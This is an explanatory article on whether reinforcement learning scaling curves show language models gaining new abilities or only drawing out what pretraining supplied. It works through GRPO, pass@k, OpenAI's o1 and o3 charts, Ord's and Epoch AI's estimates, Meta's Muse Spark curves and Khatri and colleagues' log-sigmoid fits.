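# Reinforcement learning scaling curves: do they show language models improving without limit, or only drawing out what pretraining put there?

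## The two readings and what each predicts

A reinforcement learning scaling curve plots a language model's test score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Scores rise with compute, but researchers disagree about why. On the elicitation reading, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at producing what it could already produce, so the gains end once those existing abilities are fully drawn out. On the open-ended reading, it adds abilities that the model lacked and keeps adding them as long as compute grows. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes this as a central debate among theorists.

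### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model starts as a neural network with random parameters. Developers pretrain it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to each token in the text, given the tokens before it. The result is called a base model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining gives every token the same weight, whatever its quality. A base model therefore continues a text in the ways its training text made likely. Given a mathematics question, it may write a correct solution, a wrong one or nonsense, each with some probability.

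Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes those probabilities. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a base model was trained into R1-Zero without any human-written solutions. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program then rewarded answers that reached the correct result and followed a required format.

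The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. Its central quantity is the advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Other terms in the formula limit how far one update can move the model. Wang and colleagues note that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in an answer that ends correctly is reinforced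 as much as the good steps.

Pretraining fits the same scheme, with a weight of 1 on every token. The other difference is that people wrote most of the pretraining text, whereas in RLVR the model learns from answers it wrote itself.

If all 16 answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and each answer's advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If all 16 are correct, the mean is 1 and each advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero.) Either way, the model learns nothing from the problem, although the 16 answers take as much computation as any others.

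If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of 16 contains both correct and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. A mixed group is nearly certain at p = 50% and becomes less likely as p approaches 0 or 100%. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the useful range at success rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups are mixed, a figure that matches groups of eight rather than 16. The balance within a group also matters. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) counts the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer that the algorithm can contrast, and finds 64 in a group of 16 with eight correct answers and 15 in a group with one correct answer.

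Beliaev calls the set of problems with almost no successes the "dead zone". On a set of hard mathematics problems, a small model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% at least once in 16 attempts. Giving a 0.6-billion-parameter model the opening part of a correct solution, then withdrawing this help late in training, more than doubled its accuracy at equal training compute. So a run can stall because it has run out of problems that give a signal, and outside help can restart it.

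Training runs also use each problem only a few times. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero went through its training questions about 1.6 times, making roughly 26 attempts at each. If its success rate on a question had stayed at 0.1%, it would have had about a 2.5% chance of answering that question correctly at least once. Any improvement on such questions must therefore have come mostly from training on other questions.

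The horizontal axis of a scaling curve is RL compute, the computation used for reinforcement learning. Researchers measure it in different units. Training steps are easy to report, but the compute per step depends on how many answers it contains. GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) depend on the chip. Counting arithmetic operations avoids both problems. Beliaev counts two operations per model parameter for each token the model generates and six for each token used in an update. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

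### Counting success in one attempt or in many

The usual vertical axis is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k independent attempts. For one problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because the model misses the problem only if it fails all k times.

| Success rate per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
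|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% |

Success rates of 1% and 0.1% differ little in accuracy but greatly in pass@256. The middle column also gives the chance that a group of 16 training attempts contains a correct answer to reinforce. This happens about once in seven visits to a problem with a 1% success rate, and about once in 63 visits to one with a 0.1% rate.

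A benchmark's average pass@k depends on both its average pass@1 and how much success rates vary from problem to problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example with 29 grade-school mathematics problems, on which the base model's average success rate was 23.5%. If every problem had had that rate, pass@16 would have been 98.6%. The measured figure was 91%, because some problems were much harder for the model than others.

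Guessing causes a different difficulty. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guesser has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, and a 22.6% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts (bottom row of the table). Some researchers therefore read samples of the successful solutions.

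Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, as a stand-in for everything a base model can do, often with k between 128 and 1,024. It is only a stand-in because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any correct solution. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, even random typing would find a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore speaks of "effective" support, meaning that correct solutions turn up often enough to be found in a feasible number of attempts. Any claim that an ability is new therefore depends on a sampling budget, whether or not the claim's author states one.

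### The case for each reading

In its strongest form, the elicitation reading holds that pretraining determines what a model can do, and that RLVR changes only how often the model does it. Yue and colleagues write that the reasoning abilities of RLVR-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". The way RLVR works gives this some support, because it can only reinforce answers that the model has itself produced, and a problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) adds theoretical support, reporting that improving much on the base model may, in the worst case, require a number of reward checks that grows exponentially. Such cases may be rare in practice, though, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often they occur.

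There is also direct evidence that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the likeliest next token, and got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The problems were easy and the model was already specialised in mathematics, and the paper also concludes that longer training can add modest genuine improvements. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer could bring its performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart. Where this works, much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from starting answers better.

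The strongest version of the open-ended reading holds that reinforcement learning discovers methods that pretraining did not supply, and that each discovery brings others within reach. One argument for it is that each update changes the model that generates the next answers, so the answers that sampling is likely to find also change. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It will produce the whole solution once in 10,000 attempts on average. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model will produce the whole solution once in four attempts on average, although it may never have done so early in training.

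DeepSeek-AI argued for a version of this view. It claimed that training on human solutions limits a model to the level of the people who wrote them, so it skipped that stage to leave room for methods unlike human ones. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its answers grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts. The company called this process "self-evolution". But both accuracy figures are pass@1, so they are consistent with the elicitation reading if the base model's best-of-many score was high enough. *Beyond the Black Box* makes a more specific claim against that reading, that long training with periodic resets of the model led to strategies absent from the base model.

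The two camps differ less in their detailed claims than in their slogans. Yue and colleagues apply their conclusion only to current RLVR methods, and they suggest that continued scaling and multi-turn training might overcome the limit. Qu argues that the answer depends on the model and the task. If the model already produces complete solutions when sampled, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has mastered each component skill but almost never combines them, it may learn the combination, provided correct attempts are frequent enough to earn rewards. If it lacks the component skills, reinforcement learning has little to reinforce.

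The answer matters for deciding how much to spend on reinforcement learning (RL). If a base model's best-of-many score is 70% and its RL-trained version has reached 60% accuracy, the elicitation reading predicts that the next tenfold increase in RL compute will add at most about ten points, and the one after that almost nothing. On the open-ended reading, the next tenfold increase might add as much as the last. Each increase also takes more compute. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75%, one tenfold increase brings RL to 37.5% of pretraining compute, and a second brings it to 3.75 times pretraining compute. The answer also bears on whether to expect language models to surpass human skill as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, after learning chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself from random moves.

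### Four signatures

Four patterns in the evidence seem, at first sight, to tell the readings apart.

If reinforcement learning keeps adding abilities, each tenfold increase in compute should add about as many points as the one before (a log-linear gain). If it only draws out abilities already present from pretraining, the gains should shrink and the curve should bend into an S-shape. The test is to fit a curve to the early part of a run and see where the later points fall. Khatri and colleagues do this with an S-shaped curve whose ceiling, A, is the score at unlimited compute. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, every such curve must flatten somewhere, so the height at which it flattens is more informative than the fact that it does.

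On the elicitation reading, accuracy should climb towards the base model's best-of-many score and stop there, because perfect elicitation would let the trained model solve at the first attempt every problem that the base model can solve in many. On the open-ended reading, accuracy should pass that score. Yue and colleagues measure the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. A fuller test compares the two models at every number of attempts, k, and looks for a crossover beyond which the base model solves more problems than the trained one.

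A decline in the variety of a model's solutions seems to support the elicitation reading. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising those of some answers lowers those of others. If training adds no new answers, repeated updates should leave a few favoured methods per problem and eliminate rare ones, including some that were the only way the model could reach a solution. If the model keeps discovering new methods, they should maintain the variety. Researchers test this by tracking how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers during training. They also check whether pass@256 falls while pass@1 rises.

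Success on problems that the base model never solved seems the most direct sign of a new ability. The open-ended reading predicts such successes, and more of them as training goes on, while the elicitation reading predicts none, except on problems whose success rate was too low for the sampling to detect. To test this, researchers collect problems that the base model failed in a large number of attempts, train the model, and count how many it then solves. The number of attempts matters a great deal because a base model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, and 1,024 straight failures leave room for about 0.3%. At 0.3%, a training group of 16 attempts would contain a correct answer about once in 21 visits to the problem, and reinforcement learning could amplify those rare successes.

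## Curves published by the developers of large models

The best-known curves of test score against RL compute come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced its reasoning model o1. Two charts plot o1's pass@1 on AIME, a mathematics exam, against compute on a logarithmic axis. The left-hand chart shows the compute used for o1's reinforcement learning. The right-hand chart shows inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer questions and which grows with the length of its reasoning. In both charts, the points lie close to a rising straight line.

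### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI published these charts without numbers on the compute axes. In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, judging that each axis spanned almost exactly a hundredfold increase. He confirmed this a month later in the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from a copy of the charts in which OpenAI had filled in relative numbers. A hundred times more RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. A hundred times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.

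In April 2025, OpenAI showed another chart in its launch video for o3, the successor to o1. The chart uses a different version of the AIME and covers a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the first thousandfold with o1 and the last tenfold with o3. Ord reads the scores as rising from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI, concluded in 2025 that it most likely measures RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25%, which would be implausible if the axis included pretraining.

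The gain per tenfold increase is nearly the same in the two charts, and in the second it holds over a 10,000-fold range. This is the best published case of a log-linear gain for a large commercial model. In the post announcing o3, OpenAI (2025) described this as the same trend seen in GPT pretraining, where more compute had meant better performance. But the o3 end of the line reflects several changes. OpenAI reports in the post that it raised both training compute and the amount of reasoning at inference tenfold, and it does not mention whether o3 started from the same base model as o1.

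AIME scores also cannot exceed 100%, and one more tenfold increase on the o3 line would bring the score to about 104%. Ord assumes that the straight line is the middle of a larger S-curve. When OpenAI let the models run Python code, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME and the smaller o4-mini scored 99.5%. The AIME therefore cannot show whether the next tenfold increase would have helped as much as the last. A harder test could show this, but its curve would start from a low score and could not be joined to the old one.

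The charts also do not allow a comparison with a base model's best-of-many score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 9.3% in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME and 13.4% by majority vote over 64 attempts, while o1 scored 74.4% and 83.3%. A majority vote is much stricter than pass@64. A model that finds the right answer in five of 64 attempts passes under pass@64, but it will usually lose the vote if it repeats some wrong answer more often. OpenAI also did not identify GPT-4o as the base model of o1. The rise from 26% to 88% could therefore have taken place entirely below the base model's best-of-many score, or it could have passed that score early on. A straight line does not show which happened, because reweighting, which only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, can also produce one.

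### What a tenfold increase buys

Ord used the two slopes to estimate how much more RL compute would match the jump from one generation of GPT models to the next. On the AIME, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so 10,000 times more RL compute gives about the same gain as 100 times more inference compute. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Drawing on earlier research, Ord treated that increase as equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference compute. Matching it with RL would take twice as many orders of magnitude, six instead of three, or about a million times more RL compute.

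The first step, from the slopes to 10,000, describes the charts well. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 of these increases, or about 4,300 times as much compute. At the o3 chart's 15.5 points, it takes about 7,400 times as much. A logistic S-curve through the two ends of the o1 line gives about 11,000. Ord's round figure is within a factor of three of all these estimates.

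Ord's further checks are less independent than they look. On charts of performance against the number of tokens used, o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens. This fits the rule that ten times more RL compute is worth about three times more inference, since o3 had ten times more RL compute than o1. GPT-5 likewise matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark, which Ord notes is what one would expect if GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in RL compute. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison cannot be used to test the rule.

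The weakest step is the trade-off between training and inference compute, for which Ord cites two sources. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play the board game Hex and varied how far each one searched through possible moves during play. Ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less search. At that rate, 100 times more training compute would make up for about 225 times less search, well short of Ord's 1,000. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, surveyed several techniques and estimated that 100 times less training compute could be offset by 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute on sequential reasoning tasks. Ord's figure is the top of that range. Their summary table gives no measured trade-off for chains of thought, the written-out reasoning that o1 relies on.

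In an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord estimated that ten times more inference is worth half to one order of magnitude more pretraining. By that estimate, matching a GPT-sized jump would take 100 to 10,000 times more inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the larger model reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many.

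| Source of the exchange rate | Inference increase worth 100 times more pretraining | RL increase by Ord's doubling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 100 | 10,000 |
| MIRI, extended to two orders of magnitude | about 200 | about 43,000 |
| Jones | 225 | about 50,000 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end (Ord's choice) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Forethought, high end | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

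The million could thus be 100 times too high or too low. This hardly matters for Ord's practical conclusion, because a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining could not afford even 10,000 times more. The conclusion depends much more on the slope of the RL curve. If better methods doubled the slope, reinforcement learning would gain as much per tenfold increase as inference does. The figures in the right-hand column would then fall to those in the middle one, and the million would become a thousand.

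Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the main published reply to Ord, questions this. It points out that the slopes come from a few data points and that outsiders lack details that often affect scaling trends. It also cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which an improved training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when it was a small part of the total cost, so later methods have probably improved on the o1 slope. That improvement is a reasonable guess, but no developer has published a curve that would confirm it.

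Ord also argues that the slope should be shallow because reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn from per arithmetic operation as pretraining does. But a constant disadvantage shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. To flatten the slope, the disadvantage has to grow during training, as it would if answers got longer. If the average answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That alone would halve the slope. It would also mean that a developer could recover some of the loss by keeping answers short.

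Ord also argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer reasoning worthwhile, which a developer must pay for every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Epoch AI accepts much of this but expects the burden to fade, since the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which made the result about three times cheaper after allowing for its higher price per token. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the trend may overstate the real fall in cost. These costs affect how fast AI spreads but have little bearing on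 whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

### How long reinforcement learning stays cheap

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers were spending so little on it. Ord gives the example that if RL compute was 1% of pretraining compute for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase raised the total training bill by less than a tenth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the sum to hundreds of millions and billions.

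Few developers disclose the actual shares, and the figures that exist differ widely.

| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 operations | under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from the technical report |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 operations | under 1% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
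| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 operations | about 20% | Epoch AI, outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | not published | about 100% | xAI's launch chart, as Ord reads it |

The two DeepSeek rows differ by a factor of five, probably mostly because the estimates used different methods. The lower figure comes from comparing hours on the same type of chip, while the higher one relies on an outside guess at how many tokens the model generated. The two smallest shares also understate the role of reinforcement learning. Before applying it, Microsoft and Nvidia trained their models on reasoning written by other models, which passed on part of what the other models had learned through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI rates both models' benchmark scores as impressive, with Llama-Nemotron's comparable to o1's, so a high score is a poor guide to how much compute went into a model's reinforcement learning.

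If xAI's chart is accurate, Grok 4 marks the end of the period when RL compute could grow tenfold without greatly raising total training compute. Once RL and pretraining compute are equal, ten times more RL compute multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5, and each further tenfold increase raises the total almost tenfold. Ord's October post allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL compute, before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November paper allowed for one or two jumps, from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. Epoch AI had already forecast in 2025 that RL compute would reach the limits of total compute within about a year and then grow about fourfold a year, in step with training compute as a whole.

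Frontier models have kept improving in 2026, with no clear break in the trend on broad measures of capability. This is weak evidence against Ord, because he allowed for further jumps and his claim was about cost. Closed developers do not disclose their RL compute, so outsiders cannot tell how many tenfold increases the 2026 models received. Other inputs also changed. Meta reports that its new pretraining methods match its previous model's capability with less than a tenth of the compute, and a better base model raises every later score regardless of what reinforcement learning adds.

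Developers also kept scaling after it became expensive. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of its data, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate near $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If RL compute grew at those rates, each tenfold increase would take 20 to 25 months, whereas OpenAI made the tenfold step from o1 to o3 within a few months. On a curve with OpenAI's slope, a tenfold increase would still add about 16 points, but gains would come several times more slowly. This slowdown would come from budgets, and it could easily be mistaken for a limit on what the model can learn.

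### Meta's curves for Muse Spark

The most informative later disclosure is *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), which includes curves from the reinforcement learning of Muse Spark, Meta's new reasoning model. On training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 grew log-linearly with RL compute, measured in training steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems held out of training. Meta concluded that reinforcement learning was making the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning.

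The held-out curve is good evidence that the gains came from more than memorised answers. The conclusion about variety is much less secure, because a model can raise its pass@16 while using fewer methods. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, by any of several methods, and training leaves it with a single method that works half the time. Its pass@16 rises from 56% to nearly 100%.

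Pass@16 can rise even when training leaves the model able to solve fewer problems. For example, a model might solve half the problems in a set with a 5% success rate per attempt and the other half with a 1% rate, and training might then raise the first rate to 50% and lower the second to zero.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3% | 35% | 96% |
| After training | 25% | 50% | 50% |

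In this case, both of Meta's curves would rise even though the model had lost half the problems it could once have solved with enough attempts. The example is extreme, and there is no evidence that Muse Spark behaved this way, but 16 attempts are too few to rule it out. The held-out curve cannot rule it out either, because it records only accuracy. A flat or falling pass@16 would have been a warning sign, so Meta's rising curve does exclude the worst kind of collapse on problems of moderate difficulty.

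Counting compute in steps also makes the slope hard to interpret. The compute used in a step depends on how long the model's answers are, and Meta deliberately changed their length by rewarding correct answers minus a penalty for thinking time. On tests such as AIME, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to compress its reasoning into far fewer tokens, and after that its answers grew longer again and its scores rose further. A step in the compressed phase uses less compute than one just before it. Gains that are regular per tenfold increase in steps may therefore be irregular per tenfold increase in arithmetic operations, and Meta's slope can't be compared with the 16 points in OpenAI's charts.

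Other developers have made the same claim without publishing curves. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic finds scores rising log-linearly with the length of training on a wide variety of RL tasks, not just mathematics contests, and that pretraining scales the same way. Anthropic is in a position to know, but it also sells such models and so has an interest in the claim. Even if the claim is true, reinforcement learning could scale log-linearly, as pretraining does, and still gain much less from each tenfold increase in training, as Ord argues.

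### Gains from longer reasoning

The changes in the length of Muse Spark's reasoning illustrate the hardest confound in all these curves. Reinforcement learning makes models reason for longer, and longer reasoning raises scores, so a curve of score against RL compute combines the effect of what the model has learned with the effect of longer reasoning.

Ord used Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models to try to separate the gain at equal reasoning length from the gain due to longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a reasoning model probably derived from Sonnet 3.6, which he treats as the base model. Sonnet 3.7 scored slightly better than Sonnet 3.6 at equal length, but most of its gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which reinforcement learning had made productive. He acknowledges elsewhere that reasoning models beat their base models on mathematics and science even with extended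 thinking switched off, a fact that others cite against him. His comparison also assumes that nothing else changed between the two Sonnet models, which only Anthropic could confirm.

The o1 and o3 data suggest a different split. If o3 matches o1 with a third of the tokens, then at equal length it should score about 14 points higher, the gain that a threefold increase in inference would bring at o1's slope of 30 points per tenfold increase. The RL chart shows a gain of 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Most of the RL curve's slope in this range may therefore come from gains at fixed length, with gains from longer reasoning added on top. This is a rough calculation across different benchmarks, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long its models reasoned at each point on the training curve. If they reasoned for longer at each successive point, the curve includes both effects.

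Gains from longer reasoning do not fit neatly into either reading. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. The model solves the problem in 12% of attempts, and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to check each step, and the checks catch and correct nine errors out of ten. Each step now succeeds 99% of the time, and the model solves the problem in 82% of attempts, using more tokens. This fits the elicitation reading, because training has turned an occasional success into a regular one.

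With 100 steps instead of 20, the base model's success rate is about 0.003% per attempt, and even 1,024 attempts give it less than a 3% chance of a single success. The model that checks its work solves the problem 37% of the time. This counts as a new ability if the test is solving problems that the base model never solves. Yet the model is no better at any single step, and the base model may well have checked its own answers now and then. Supporters of the elicitation reading can therefore call this the same habit used more often, while supporters of the open-ended reading can reply that the base model would not have solved the problem in any practical number of attempts.

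The open-ended reading also has trouble with this case, because it predicts that training keeps adding abilities, and here the model learned one habit. Further gains come from problems long enough to need that habit and from tokens to spend on it. If the model's answers keep getting longer as training continues, its score can climb steadily against RL compute even though it learned the habit early. The climb ends when answers reach the length that the developer will pay for, or when errors that checking cannot catch begin to dominate. Epoch AI holds that scaling reinforcement learning does let models do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute, such as many of the long software tasks used by METR, an evaluation organisation. Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that much of this comes from using longer outputs well, and it reports no trial in which the earlier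 model had a matching token budget.

One way to test whether RL adds ability or only elicits it would be to give the base model as many tokens as its RL-trained version uses, once as a single long attempt and once as many short ones. If the trained model beat only the long attempt, it might just be making better use of length, but a lead over the short attempts too would be harder to attribute to elicitation. None of the developers' curves includes either comparison.

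## Controlled experiments that vary the compute

A developer's curve often joins several models, which may differ in training method and in how long they reason. Controlled experiments remove much of this variation. Researchers train one starting model on one set of problems for as long as their budget allows, testing it at regular intervals. The largest set of such runs discussed here comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out whether the early part of a run predicts the rest, as it does in pretraining.

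Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on written-out solutions, so it had already practised long reasoning when reinforcement learning began. It then trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 48 problems and 16 attempts at each in a standard step. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, again with 16 attempts each, and recorded the average pass rate, which estimates pass@1. In most runs they cut off the reasoning at about 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence that told the model its time was up. This cap limits how much of the gain can come from longer reasoning, although answers could still grow up to that length.

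### The log-sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the fitted ceiling at unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A. B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times if B is 1 and nine times if B is 2.

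For ScaleRL, their recommended recipe, the fit gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542 GPU-hours. On this curve the model makes 90% of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000.

Two choices in the fitting procedure affect how far to trust A. The researchers left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate climbs fast and almost linearly there and does not yet follow the S-curve. They also searched for A only between 0.45 and 0.80, so the fit could not return a ceiling above 0.80. This limit probably made no difference, since the highest ceiling they report for their large runs is 0.71. Three repeats of one run gave values of A within 0.015 of one another, and the researchers treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

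### Predicting the second half of a run

The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and extended it, and the pass rates from the second half fell close to the prediction. They repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses only some of its sub-networks at a time. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its run to 45,000.

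The prediction succeeded, but the test was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. With the fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, Cmid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so the predicted rise over the second half was at most three points. The test mainly confirmed that the run would stay stable and level off where the curve predicted.

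Training with a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit. The log-sigmoid law can forecast a stable run, but it does not predict this kind of breakdown.

The forecast also depended on the choice of formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, R = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards, it gave 0.74. It gave the level at which the run flattened, near 0.65, only when Khatri and colleagues restricted the fit to the late part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The S-curve gave 0.645 from either starting point. The same early data could therefore be used to forecast a perfect score or a plateau at 65%, and only the rest of the run showed which was right.

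This is the clearest plateau in any of the experiments that vary RL compute. For this model, these problems and this recipe, the gain per tenfold increase in compute shrank. To tell whether the pretrained model sets the plateau, we need to know which changes raise or lower it.

### What moves the ceiling

In one experiment, switching to 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer was enough on its own to raise the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The pretrained model, the problems and the answer length stayed the same. In these runs, some processors write the answers while others update the model, and the two groups compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training formula divides one probability by the other, so small mismatches distort the updates. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduces the mismatch.

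The figure of 0.52 is shaky, however. The baseline recipe behind it became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so the fit covered little more than a doubling of compute. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed, though the fix did help Scout. They reversed seven design choices in this way, one at a time, training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours, and all the ceilings agreed to within about 0.02. The individual choices seem to matter mostly because they keep training from going wrong, and several can substitute for one another.

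Other changes moved the ceiling even for the finished recipe.

| Run | Fitted ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, batch of 768 answers | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The last two rows fit both readings. An elicitation theorist would expect a higher ceiling in both cases, because a different pretrained model brings different abilities, and the original model might also have solved more problems if it had been allowed longer answers. Changing the batch size (the number of answers used for each update) is a better test, because it keeps the starting model and the answer length limit the same. The gain of 3.5 points is slightly larger than the margin of error and suggests that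 the standard run did not reach the best performance that reinforcement learning could get from the same model.

The larger batch's advantage was also slow to appear. The larger batch needs about four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling. The two fitted curves cross only at around 50,000 GPU-hours, so a comparison that stopped at 16,000 would have favoured the smaller batch and missed the larger batch's higher ceiling.

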